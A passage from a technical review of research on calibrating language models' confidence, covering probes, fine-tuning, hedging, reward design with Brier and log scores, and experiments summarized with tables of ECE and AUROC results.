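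None of this shows which answers a user should doubt. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues measure accuracy, not calibration, and the spread in earlier layers may only mean that the computation is unfinished. A layer that has not yet retrieved the capital of Australia will spread its probability widely even if the model is about to answer correctly. The spread could serve as a confidence score only if it were greater for questions the model gets wrong.

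Drawing on earlier layers can reduce accuracy. In one of their tests, the program did this at every step, even where the last layer was confident, and accuracy on single attempts fell from 79.3% to 64.6%. Much of the narrowing in the last layers evidently reflects useful computation rather than a loss of uncertainty.

### Using doubt to decide where to start again

A system can use a model's uncertainty to correct the model's work instead of showing that uncertainty to a user. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in programming, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The model writes a program one line at a time, and after each line the system runs the unfinished code against a few public tests. If a test fails, the system deletes the code back to an earlier point, and the model continues from there.

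Only a failed check can trigger this rollback, however uncertain the model is. The system first goes back to the line named in the error message. If the message gives no usable line, or the same place keeps failing, it goes back to the statement where the model was least certain.

A comparison on 164 Python tasks with CodeLlama-7B separates the contributions:

| Method | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
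| Ordinary decoding | 0.23 |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty only | 0.27 |
| Rollback guided by error messages | 0.33 |
| Error messages, with uncertainty as a fallback | 0.39 |

Error messages gave the larger improvement, and uncertainty added 6 points, or about ten tasks. In a separate run with equal token budgets, the combined method solved 41% of tasks, compared with 32% for error messages alone, and used fewer tokens. On 90 harder competition problems, it solved four instead of two. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Simple measures such as token entropy did about as well as measures that require five extra passes per token.

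The analysis of individual errors was less encouraging. Average uncertainty was highest for mistakes that break a program's structure, such as syntax errors (1.85), which a compiler catches anyway. It was much lower for common logic mistakes such as undefined names (0.94), positions outside a list (0.83) and invalid values (0.70). Wu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is more useful for choosing where to go back than for predicting whether the finished program is correct.

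## Can training preserve the signal or teach the model to report it?

Methods that don't change the model's weights usually need something extra for every question, such as a probe, a second model or repeated samples. Training could remove that need, and if the model's answers included a trustworthy confidence, even users who see only text would benefit. Developers can try to undo post-training's effect on the model's probabilities, or train the model to report some measure of its own uncertainty.

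Yona and colleagues want research on both preserving the signal and teaching the model to report it. They call for "uncertainty preserving" alignment algorithms, which would make a model safe and helpful without erasing the information in its probabilities. Alignment conflicts with preserving uncertainty because standard methods concentrate probability on a few favored replies, and a model needs the rest of the distribution to hedge by the right amount.

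Teaching a model to report its doubt runs into a problem called the bootstrapping paradox. Base models learn from mostly authoritative text and rarely express doubt, so developers have to supply examples of hedging. These examples are fixed, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows. If an example answers "I'm not sure" when asked who directed a little-known film, and the model does know the director, the example teaches it to doubt something it knows. An example that was right can also become wrong when later training adds the missing fact. A confident example about a fact the model lacks teaches it to bluff.

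### Repairing the probabilities after alignment

Xiao and colleagues start from a finished assistant, since outside developers often can't get the earlier versions. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning shows the assistant multiple-choice questions and minimizes

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the letter of the right answer to question $x$. This is the log loss used in pretraining, which rewards calibrated probabilities. They trained four preference-trained models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a set of medical exam questions, then tested them on other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge. The table compares the ECE with that of a single fitted temperature.

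| Model | Same sources, before | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge, before | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did best on familiar sources, but on ARC-Challenge, adjusting the temperature worked about as well for Llama and better for Vicuna. When Xiao and colleagues checked the probability of every option instead of only the chosen one, adjusting the temperature did best for all four models on the familiar sources too. Fine-tuning took more work, but it slightly raised accuracy and did little harm to the assistants' general behavior. After fine-tuning, a judge model chose Llama's replies over GPT-4o's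 22.6% of the time, compared with 21.4% before.

A heavier version also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar sources from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no higher than with the lighter version, so the extra learning seems specific to the training sources. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy only up to some accuracy threshold, but they can't yet locate the threshold for a given network.

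The heavier version adds a penalty to limit the damage above that threshold. It groups questions by the model's confidence, measures each group's accuracy, and pulls the probability of each top answer towards its group's accuracy. When the team trained on this penalty alone, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

Xie and colleagues made a similar repair to Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. They used ordinary log loss on 35,000 examples from seven tasks. For mathematics and trivia, they sampled the model's own solutions and kept correct ones, so that it would learn from text in its own style. Training on the solutions supplied with a set of grade-school problems cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. In other examples, they gave the model its own right and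 wrong answers and trained it to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each was correct.

Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the training did more than rescale the scores. Before the training, one group of trivia answers had an average confidence of 0.98, but only 34% were correct. Afterwards, 44% of the answers in a group with a confidence of 0.46 were correct.

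The repair directly benefits a system that looks up answers when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. Before the repair, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had intermediate confidence. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

Training on the same data with GRPO (ECE 0.135, AUROC 0.809) or DPO (0.117 and 0.785) gave much weaker results. Both methods still lowered ECE from its starting value, mostly because accuracy rose. This experiment is therefore better evidence that reward-based training fails to repair calibration than that additional training of this kind makes it worse.

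Both repairs use labelled answers, and Xie and colleagues tested theirs only on the tasks it was trained on. Someone trying to teach the model to report its uncertainty would use the same kind of "Yes" and "No" examples. Without the base model's AUROC for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improved ranking was restored and how much was new. Xie and colleagues also suggest preserving the signal by keeping the model calibrated during reinforcement learning and favoring high-reward answers only at decoding time, for example by lowering the temperature.

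### Hedging in proportion to disagreement

Developers can make hedging examples fit a model by generating them from its own answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version faithful uncertainty tuning, which uses no answer key. They sample ten answers to each question and count how many of the other nine contradict each one. If three do, the answer's confidence is 0.67, which corresponds to "likely" in a table based on research into how people read probability words. A helper model works the hedge into the sentence, and they train the original model on the results with log loss.

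The training data includes all ten answers, each with its own hedge. This is meant to teach the model to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer. A model that names one director seven times in ten should still do so, but with the right hedge.

The team trained on 5,654 questions from PopQA and measured faithfulness with the version of Yona and colleagues' score that weights every level of internal confidence equally. OLMo2-13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, 0.53 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA. Prompting for hedges achieved at most 0.60. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points.

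These scores are barely above the 0.75 that uniform hedging would score. The tuned model's use of the full range of hedges is better evidence. But on PopQA it called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" 54% of the time. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." When samples disagree, the model has no settled answer, which is different from having evidence against the one it gives. "I don't know, but it may be Bryan Elsley" would describe that state better.

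### Rewarding a faithful number

Reinforcement learning can recompute the target as the model changes, so the training examples don't become outdated. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to put a confidence score after every sentence. They compare each score with the model's internal confidence, estimated from how well its samples agree. The reward also includes terms for format, correct answers, and agreement between confidence and correctness, so the method needs graded answers.

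GRPO normally reinforces a reply according to how far its reward exceeds the average for its group. Here the model must also predict how faithful its own scores are. If $F$ is the share of sentences whose scores were close enough to internal confidence and $\hat F$ is the model's prediction, then

$$Z=1-(\hat F-F)^2$$

For a reply with above-average faithfulness, the advantage becomes

$$A=(o-\bar o)+(f-\bar f)(1+Z)$$

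where $f$ is the faithfulness reward, $o$ is the sum of the other rewards, and bars mark group averages. A perfect self-assessment doubles the faithfulness term. A model that predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 has a $Z$ of 0.84, so it still gets a multiplier of 1.84. Much of the benefit could therefore come from giving faithful replies nearly twice the weight, and a comparison with and without the multiplier can't separate this from the effect of good self-assessment.

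The next table gives average scores after training on PopQA. Faithfulness here is a revised version of the measure that Eikema and colleagues used, and accuracy is the average over all ten tests.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness, PopQA | Faithfulness, nine other tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.69 | 0.66 | 31% |
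| Llama-3.1-8B | reinforcement learning, no multiplier | 0.82 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reinforcement learning with multiplier | 0.85 | 0.83 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.53 | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.57 | 0.69 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning, no multiplier | 0.75 | 0.48 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning with multiplier | 0.85 | 0.83 | 57% |

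The multiplier made little difference to Llama, but it determined whether Qwen's skill carried over to new tasks. Faithful uncertainty tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points in this comparison, far more than Eikema and colleagues found. They tested only short factual questions, while this comparison includes mathematics, and training on one-sentence answers may disrupt longer reasoning.

The trained models express uncertainty as numbers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaces the numbers in their replies with hedges. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 to 0.83 after this step. Human judges strongly preferred this wording to the wording from faithful uncertainty tuning, but a developer has to run the second model on every reply.

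### Copying a probe's score into the reply

Self-consistency is only one possible target. Xi and colleagues use the score of a probe that reads the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer. They sample 20 replies to each trivia question from Qwen3-14B and overwrite every confidence number with the probe's score. Another model rejects replies whose wording clashes with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The base version of Qwen3-14B then trains on 10,000 of the edited replies with a weighted log loss,

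$$-\sum_t w_t\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $w_t$ is above 1 for the tokens of the final score and 1 for all others. Without the extra weight, a two-digit number would count for little in a long reply. A variant gives every reply to a question the average probe score for that question.

They also trained models the same way on two other targets: the share of samples that were right and the share that agreed. Training used only TriviaQA, and the last three columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

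| Source of stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Trained on self-consistency | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
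| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

A fitted curve was enough on TriviaQA but transferred poorly to the other datasets. On those, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each dataset would get a Brier score of about 0.17. Of the sources in the table, only the models trained on probe scores beat that. Training on replies with their original confidence numbers left the ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers, not the extra training.

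Surprisingly, the probe's scores worked better than the share of right samples, even though that share was the more accurate estimate of how often the model would answer a question correctly. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined one measure's ranking of the training examples with the other's values. ECE on the other sets was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the sample shares' values, and 0.233 with the reverse. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because the probe computes it from the model's own hidden state. The share of right samples also reflects differences that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorize those differences one question at a time.

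If this is right, the probe keeps only the information in the graded answers that the model can detect from its own internal state. This is a stronger argument for internal targets than the claim that the model "already knows".

The best target may also depend on the task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five kinds of target for training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Targets based on token probabilities, agreement in meaning or the judgment of another model had poor (high) Brier scores even before training. A target designed around proper scoring rules did best.

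Training directly on outcomes was also competitive in Xi and colleagues' own tests. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence number with a Brier-style loss, had a higher AUROC on the other question sets (0.815) and a slightly better Brier score (0.136) than the model trained on probe scores, though its ECE was 0.125 and the result comes from a single run. Among replies that also stated a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of ConfTuner's replies and 0.1% of those from the model trained on probe scores.

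A model trained from the base version loses any post-training that the 10,000 trivia replies don't replace. Starting from the finished reasoning model gave an ECE of 0.135 on the other sets, compared with 0.113 from the base version, and most developers would probably accept the higher error. The probe did better than either, averaging 0.056.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli also uses a probe's scores as training targets, but keeps the assistant and adds LoRA adapters. The adapters change some of the attention weights and the feed-forward layers but not the output matrix. Before training, the eight models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, typically stated about 95% to 99% confidence, while probes on seven of them had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88.

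For models of up to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over six training runs. On question sets outside the training data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. The 70-billion-parameter model needed a two-stage version of the method, which closed only 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the number in the text. Calibration needed a separate fix, a fitted curve that brought ECE to 0.042.

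Cacioli concludes that the original problem was a readout failure. His evidence is that swapping hidden states between runs at the position where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the effect in both directions, while swapping them in the middle of the question transferred none. But the model generates its stated confidence from the hidden state at that position, so almost any training that changed the stated confidence would produce a similar result. The swaps show where the change takes effect, but they don't show whether the signal existed before training.

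### A failed distillation and its rescue

An earlier experiment by Cacioli shows that such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, he registered his method and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Setting these targets therefore requires an answer key, although measuring self-consistency alone would not. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, he planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right.

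The training lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. By the registered criteria, the project should have stopped. The stated confidence was poor because the filter had left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%, so the model could fit its training data by always stating high confidence.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, 729 of which the model had never answered correctly. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to the right question. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

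The rescued model almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence in its trivia answers. It gave 95% to about half of them, of which 77% were right, and 5% to nearly all the others, of which 22% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. The training data had pushed it towards these extremes, because the model had got 85% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. Its accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original model's. Training on wrong answers probably wasn't the reason, because the filtered version had lost just as much accuracy without them.

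Cacioli says the result recovers about three quarters of the ranking ability of ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that score counts how many samples were right, which requires knowing the correct answers, so no real confidence signal could match it. A fairer comparison is a probe on the original model's middle layer, which reached 0.837. The result also comes from an unplanned analysis of one model and one training run. Its main lesson, that a model can't learn to express doubt from data that contains almost none, is still useful.

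### Does a readout stay valid once it becomes a target?

A measure that predicts correctness before fine-tuning may stop doing so when training targets it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that even ordinary fine-tuning, with no confidence target, can greatly change how well a measure predicts correctness. In one set of results on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the ranking score for average token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.02, where zero means no better than chance. The ranking score for a measure based on the ratio between alternative outputs rose from 0.09 to 0.32 over the same training.

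The risk depends on how the method obtains its target. Xi, Eikema and Cacioli all compute their targets before training starts, so the model can't influence them, but the targets can go out of date. Cacioli's probe-targeted training changed 17% of answers, and for those the target described an answer the model no longer gave. Generating new data after every major update fixes this. For Eikema and colleagues, generating the data took about 15 hours and fine-tuning took another two and a half hours on one GPU, which is little compute compared with most post-training.

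Eikema and colleagues also tested whether their target still described the model after tuning. They drew 20 answers to each question from the tuned model and compared their meanings with those of the original model's answers. The two sets differed only slightly more than two sets from the original model differed from each other. Tuning had changed the model's hedges but left the uncertainty they were supposed to describe mostly the same.

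If the reward is recomputed during training, the model can change its underlying uncertainty as well as how it reports it. Suppose it answers "Canberra" in 60% of samples but states 95% confidence. It can close the gap by stating 60% or by answering "Canberra" 95% of the time, and the reward for faithfulness is the same either way. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards based on a model's own confidence helped at first but harmed performance as training continued.

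Their results suggest this did not happen on a large scale in their own models. The Brier score of internal confidence, measured against correct answers, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. If the models had merely learned to repeat themselves, the score should have got worse. The reward terms for accuracy and calibration, which rely on graded answers, probably helped protect the internal signal. Llama's score was even better without the metacognitive multiplier, at 0.20, so greater faithfulness did not come with a better internal signal.

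Methods that steer a model with a live probe can also make the probe's score unreliable if they change layers before the one it reads, because those changes alter its input. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) therefore changes only later layers. Fine-tuning usually changes layers both before and after the one the probe reads, so a developer who plans to keep using a probe should test it again on the fine-tuned model.

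A trained model might also give good confidence estimates without using its internal uncertainty. Yona and colleagues worry that models will instead learn simple rules, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. The probe that Xi and colleagues used as a teacher makes this more likely because it mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Its AUROC was only 0.65 when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. A model could imitate much of the probe's output by learning which questions look hard.

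The trained models also learn the probe's mistakes. Xi and colleagues repeated their experiment on MMLU, asking each test question with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was 0.67, and the trained models were similarly confident. Training improved ECE on the whole test from 0.085 to 0.023 but did not make these confident errors detectable.

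Yona and colleagues point to tests that could separate self-knowledge from imitation, such as inserting a known concept into the hidden states or checking whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. The bootstrapping problem suggests another test, in which a developer teaches a trained model new facts about obscure people, without new examples of hedging, and then asks about them. If its stated confidence rises with its accuracy, the model is using information about its own knowledge, but if it keeps hedging, it has learned to hedge on questions that look difficult.

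## What do models learn when confidence is trained on right and wrong answers?

Training on outcomes can correct errors that a model would learn from targets such as probe scores and self-consistency. If a model states 95% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right, it loses reward until it lowers its stated confidence, even if its hidden states contain no sign of uncertainty.

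This is the best argument for training on right and wrong answers, but it works only if the model can recognize the group. The model might do that using its own uncertainty, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Only its uncertainty is likely to help with questions unlike those graded in training.

### Early training on outcomes

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. GPT-3 first answered 100 questions from each of about 100 types, which differed in operation, number of digits and format. The training target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. This target is crude. Because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications, the target confidence for "10 × 10 = 100" could be low.

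The training covered only addition and subtraction. On new questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.37, and the best constant confidence from the training set scored 0.34. On multiplication and division, the answer's probability did best (0.104), and the stated confidence (0.155) did no better than the constant (0.153).

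Lin and colleagues think GPT-3 was able to generalize because pretraining had already built representations that correlate with uncertainty. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000, which fits that view. They also argue that GPT-3 had not simply learned to report its output probabilities or to follow cues such as the size of the numbers. Their explanation for one of the earliest successes of outcome training is therefore compatible with the view that calibration methods should read out uncertainty the model already holds.

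Kapoor and colleagues trained their model on a separate grade for each answer, so it could also learn differences between questions of the same type. But this kind of supervised training uses a fixed set of graded answers, while reinforcement learning grades new answers as the model changes.

### Why the reward favors an honest number

The reward that Damani and colleagues use, a point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, can be written more simply. Let $p$ be the confidence the model states. The reward is $2p-p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

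$$q(2p-p^2)+(1-q)(-p^2)=2pq-p^2$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2q-2p$, which is zero at $p=q$, and the second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
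| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

At the best value of $p$, the expected reward is $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward with only the Brier penalty would not always favor that answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score.

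The log score has the same problem even when the developer adds a point for right answers. The honest 60% answer then earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, and the absurd answer still earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that combining a point for right answers with a scoring rule avoids this problem if the rule is bounded, as the Brier score is.

$q$ is an average over all the questions that look alike to the model. Suppose the model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, the best it can do is state 0.6 every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If it can, it does best by stating 0.9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second, for an average reward of (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The reward therefore gives the model an incentive to use any feature that separates the two kinds, whether that feature is internal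 doubt, the topic or the length of the question. This guarantees an incentive to be calibrated, but doesn't determine which features the model will use.

### How well reward training works

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. It learned to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and state its confidence. The table compares this model with one trained on correctness alone. The other sets in the table are six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

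| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, last-layer probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-only model, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
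| Model trained with the Brier term, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0% for the correctness-only model. On the other datasets, accuracy was slightly higher with the term, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

On HotpotQA, the answer probability ranked answers a little better than the trained confidence did. The answer probability had a poor expected calibration error (ECE), but a fitted curve might have corrected that, and the comparison didn't include one. The results for trained confidence were stronger on the other datasets, where it ranked answers clearly better than anything measured on the correctness-only model. But its ECE of 0.21 is too high for a user to treat the stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

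After training on mathematics, the probability the model gave its answer was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52), because the model had usually settled on its answer while reasoning. The confidence trained with the Brier term reached an AUROC of 0.67. First training the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 0.78, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 44%, compared with 53% for the model trained only for correctness.

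Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained only for correctness was asked for the same analysis, its ECE fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

The confidence scores were also less coherent on unfamiliar questions. If a model gives different answers to the same question in repeated attempts, and only one can be right, its confidence in those answers should total at most 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets.

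*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score and avoids the problem of absurd answers in another way. The model first writes its answer, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training rewards only the confidence. Since the answer is already fixed, the model can't increase its reward by making the answer worse. The method also keeps the probability used in the score from getting too close to 0 or 1, since a wrong answer at full confidence would otherwise carry an infinite penalty.

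After this training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B was as accurate as before (63%), and its stated confidence ranked answers better than the internal measures in the comparison:

| Confidence score on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Probability of the answer text | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Self-consistency | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
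| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The result suggests that the model had learned something about its accuracy that agreement between samples doesn't capture. The advantage over the probe was less consistent. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.869 against 0.865) and a lower ECE.

On unfamiliar tests, the trained Llama's AUROC fell to 0.64 for common-sense questions and 0.66 for medical ones. The probe did worse, at 0.54 and 0.55. Training left the ECE on common-sense questions almost unchanged, at 0.29.

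Bani-Harouni and colleagues nevertheless argue that the model's internal state already encodes information about truth, and that training lets the model state this information as a probability. Their results fit this interpretation but don't test it, because a model that had instead learned which trivia topics it is weak on would also do well on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere.

### What changes inside the model

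Comparing the network before and after training is more direct. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with the same reward of $2p-p^2$ or $-p^2$. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and average stated confidence from 0.87 to 0.40, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Lower confidence alone can't account for the improvement. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy would produce a Brier score of 0.23, while the trained model's own confidence scored 0.166. The correlation between confidence and the share of repeated attempts that were right also rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

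The low overall ECE hides errors that partly cancel out. In a separate evaluation with 500 questions from each of five datasets, the trained model was underconfident by about 0.21 on TriviaQA and overconfident by about 0.16 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The model had evidently not learned how much more accurate it is on trivia.

Guo and colleagues also compared the method with simpler ones. The trained model had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.185 for a single fitted temperature. Supervised training on graded answers, in the style of Kapoor and colleagues, gave an ECE of 0.226 and lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 21.1%. The comparison left out Platt scaling and isotonic regression, the fitted curves that would have been the strongest baselines on ECE.

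Guo and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much training had changed the network. CKA compares how two models arrange the same examples, and equals 1 if the arrangements of hidden states match apart from rotation and overall scale. At the position of the confidence number, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. The output also changed mainly at that number, while the reasoning stayed mostly the same. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had.

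They contrast this with a second form of training, in which the model writes a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it is unsure. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, writing it pays when

$$3.5q>5q-2(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker is therefore a yes-or-no version of a confidence score, with a cut-off set by the reward.

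This training changed the late layers much more, although the weights moved by a similar amount in both cases. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model had to build a new internal state for the marker. But writing a marker mid-sentence is a new behavior, and a model may need new representations for it even if it has learned nothing new about its accuracy.

The model's behavior fits this more modest reading. The published averages across six datasets imply that the model marked 46% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones before training, and 82% and 36% afterwards. Training made the marker much more common but hardly changed the gap between the two rates. The figures from before training may overstate how well the model separated wrong answers from right ones, since it often failed to give a final answer, and those replies presumably counted as wrong.

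CKA mostly reflects the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it could miss a small new feature that matters a great deal for confidence. A value near 1 shows that training didn't reorganize the network, but training could still have added information.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

The clearest evidence about what models learn comes from *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), which studied ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option.

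For each question, they recorded two numbers. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency would be high in both cases.

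Yax and colleagues added LoRA adapters and a probe on the last layer, and trained both to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. The adapted copies could no longer answer questions, so the experiment tests what models can learn and doesn't provide a method for building assistants. The test questions came from topics left out of training, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication.

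Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's score correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average. Part of the difference may come from comparing a written number with a probe's score, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every dataset.

Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence score tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions, but tracked accuracy more closely on arithmetic. On medical questions, the score correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, and it was often high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the score correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and at 0.84 with consistency, so it was low even when the model was consistently wrong.

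The same pattern held on average across the ten models. The correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on science and medicine, and 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. Easy multiplication is much closer to easy addition and harder multiplication than ophthalmology is to surgery. They therefore tested every trained model on every subject:

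| Trained on | Tested on | Score follows more closely | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | arithmetic | accuracy | 0.23 |
| arithmetic | science and medicine | consistency | 0.14 |
| science or medicine | all subjects | consistency | 0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when the subject changed. Models trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions are not a special case. The pattern also held for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, as measured by a similarity model, the closer the confidence score was to consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

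The two abilities also developed at different times. The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed about level. On science and medicine, the scores later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

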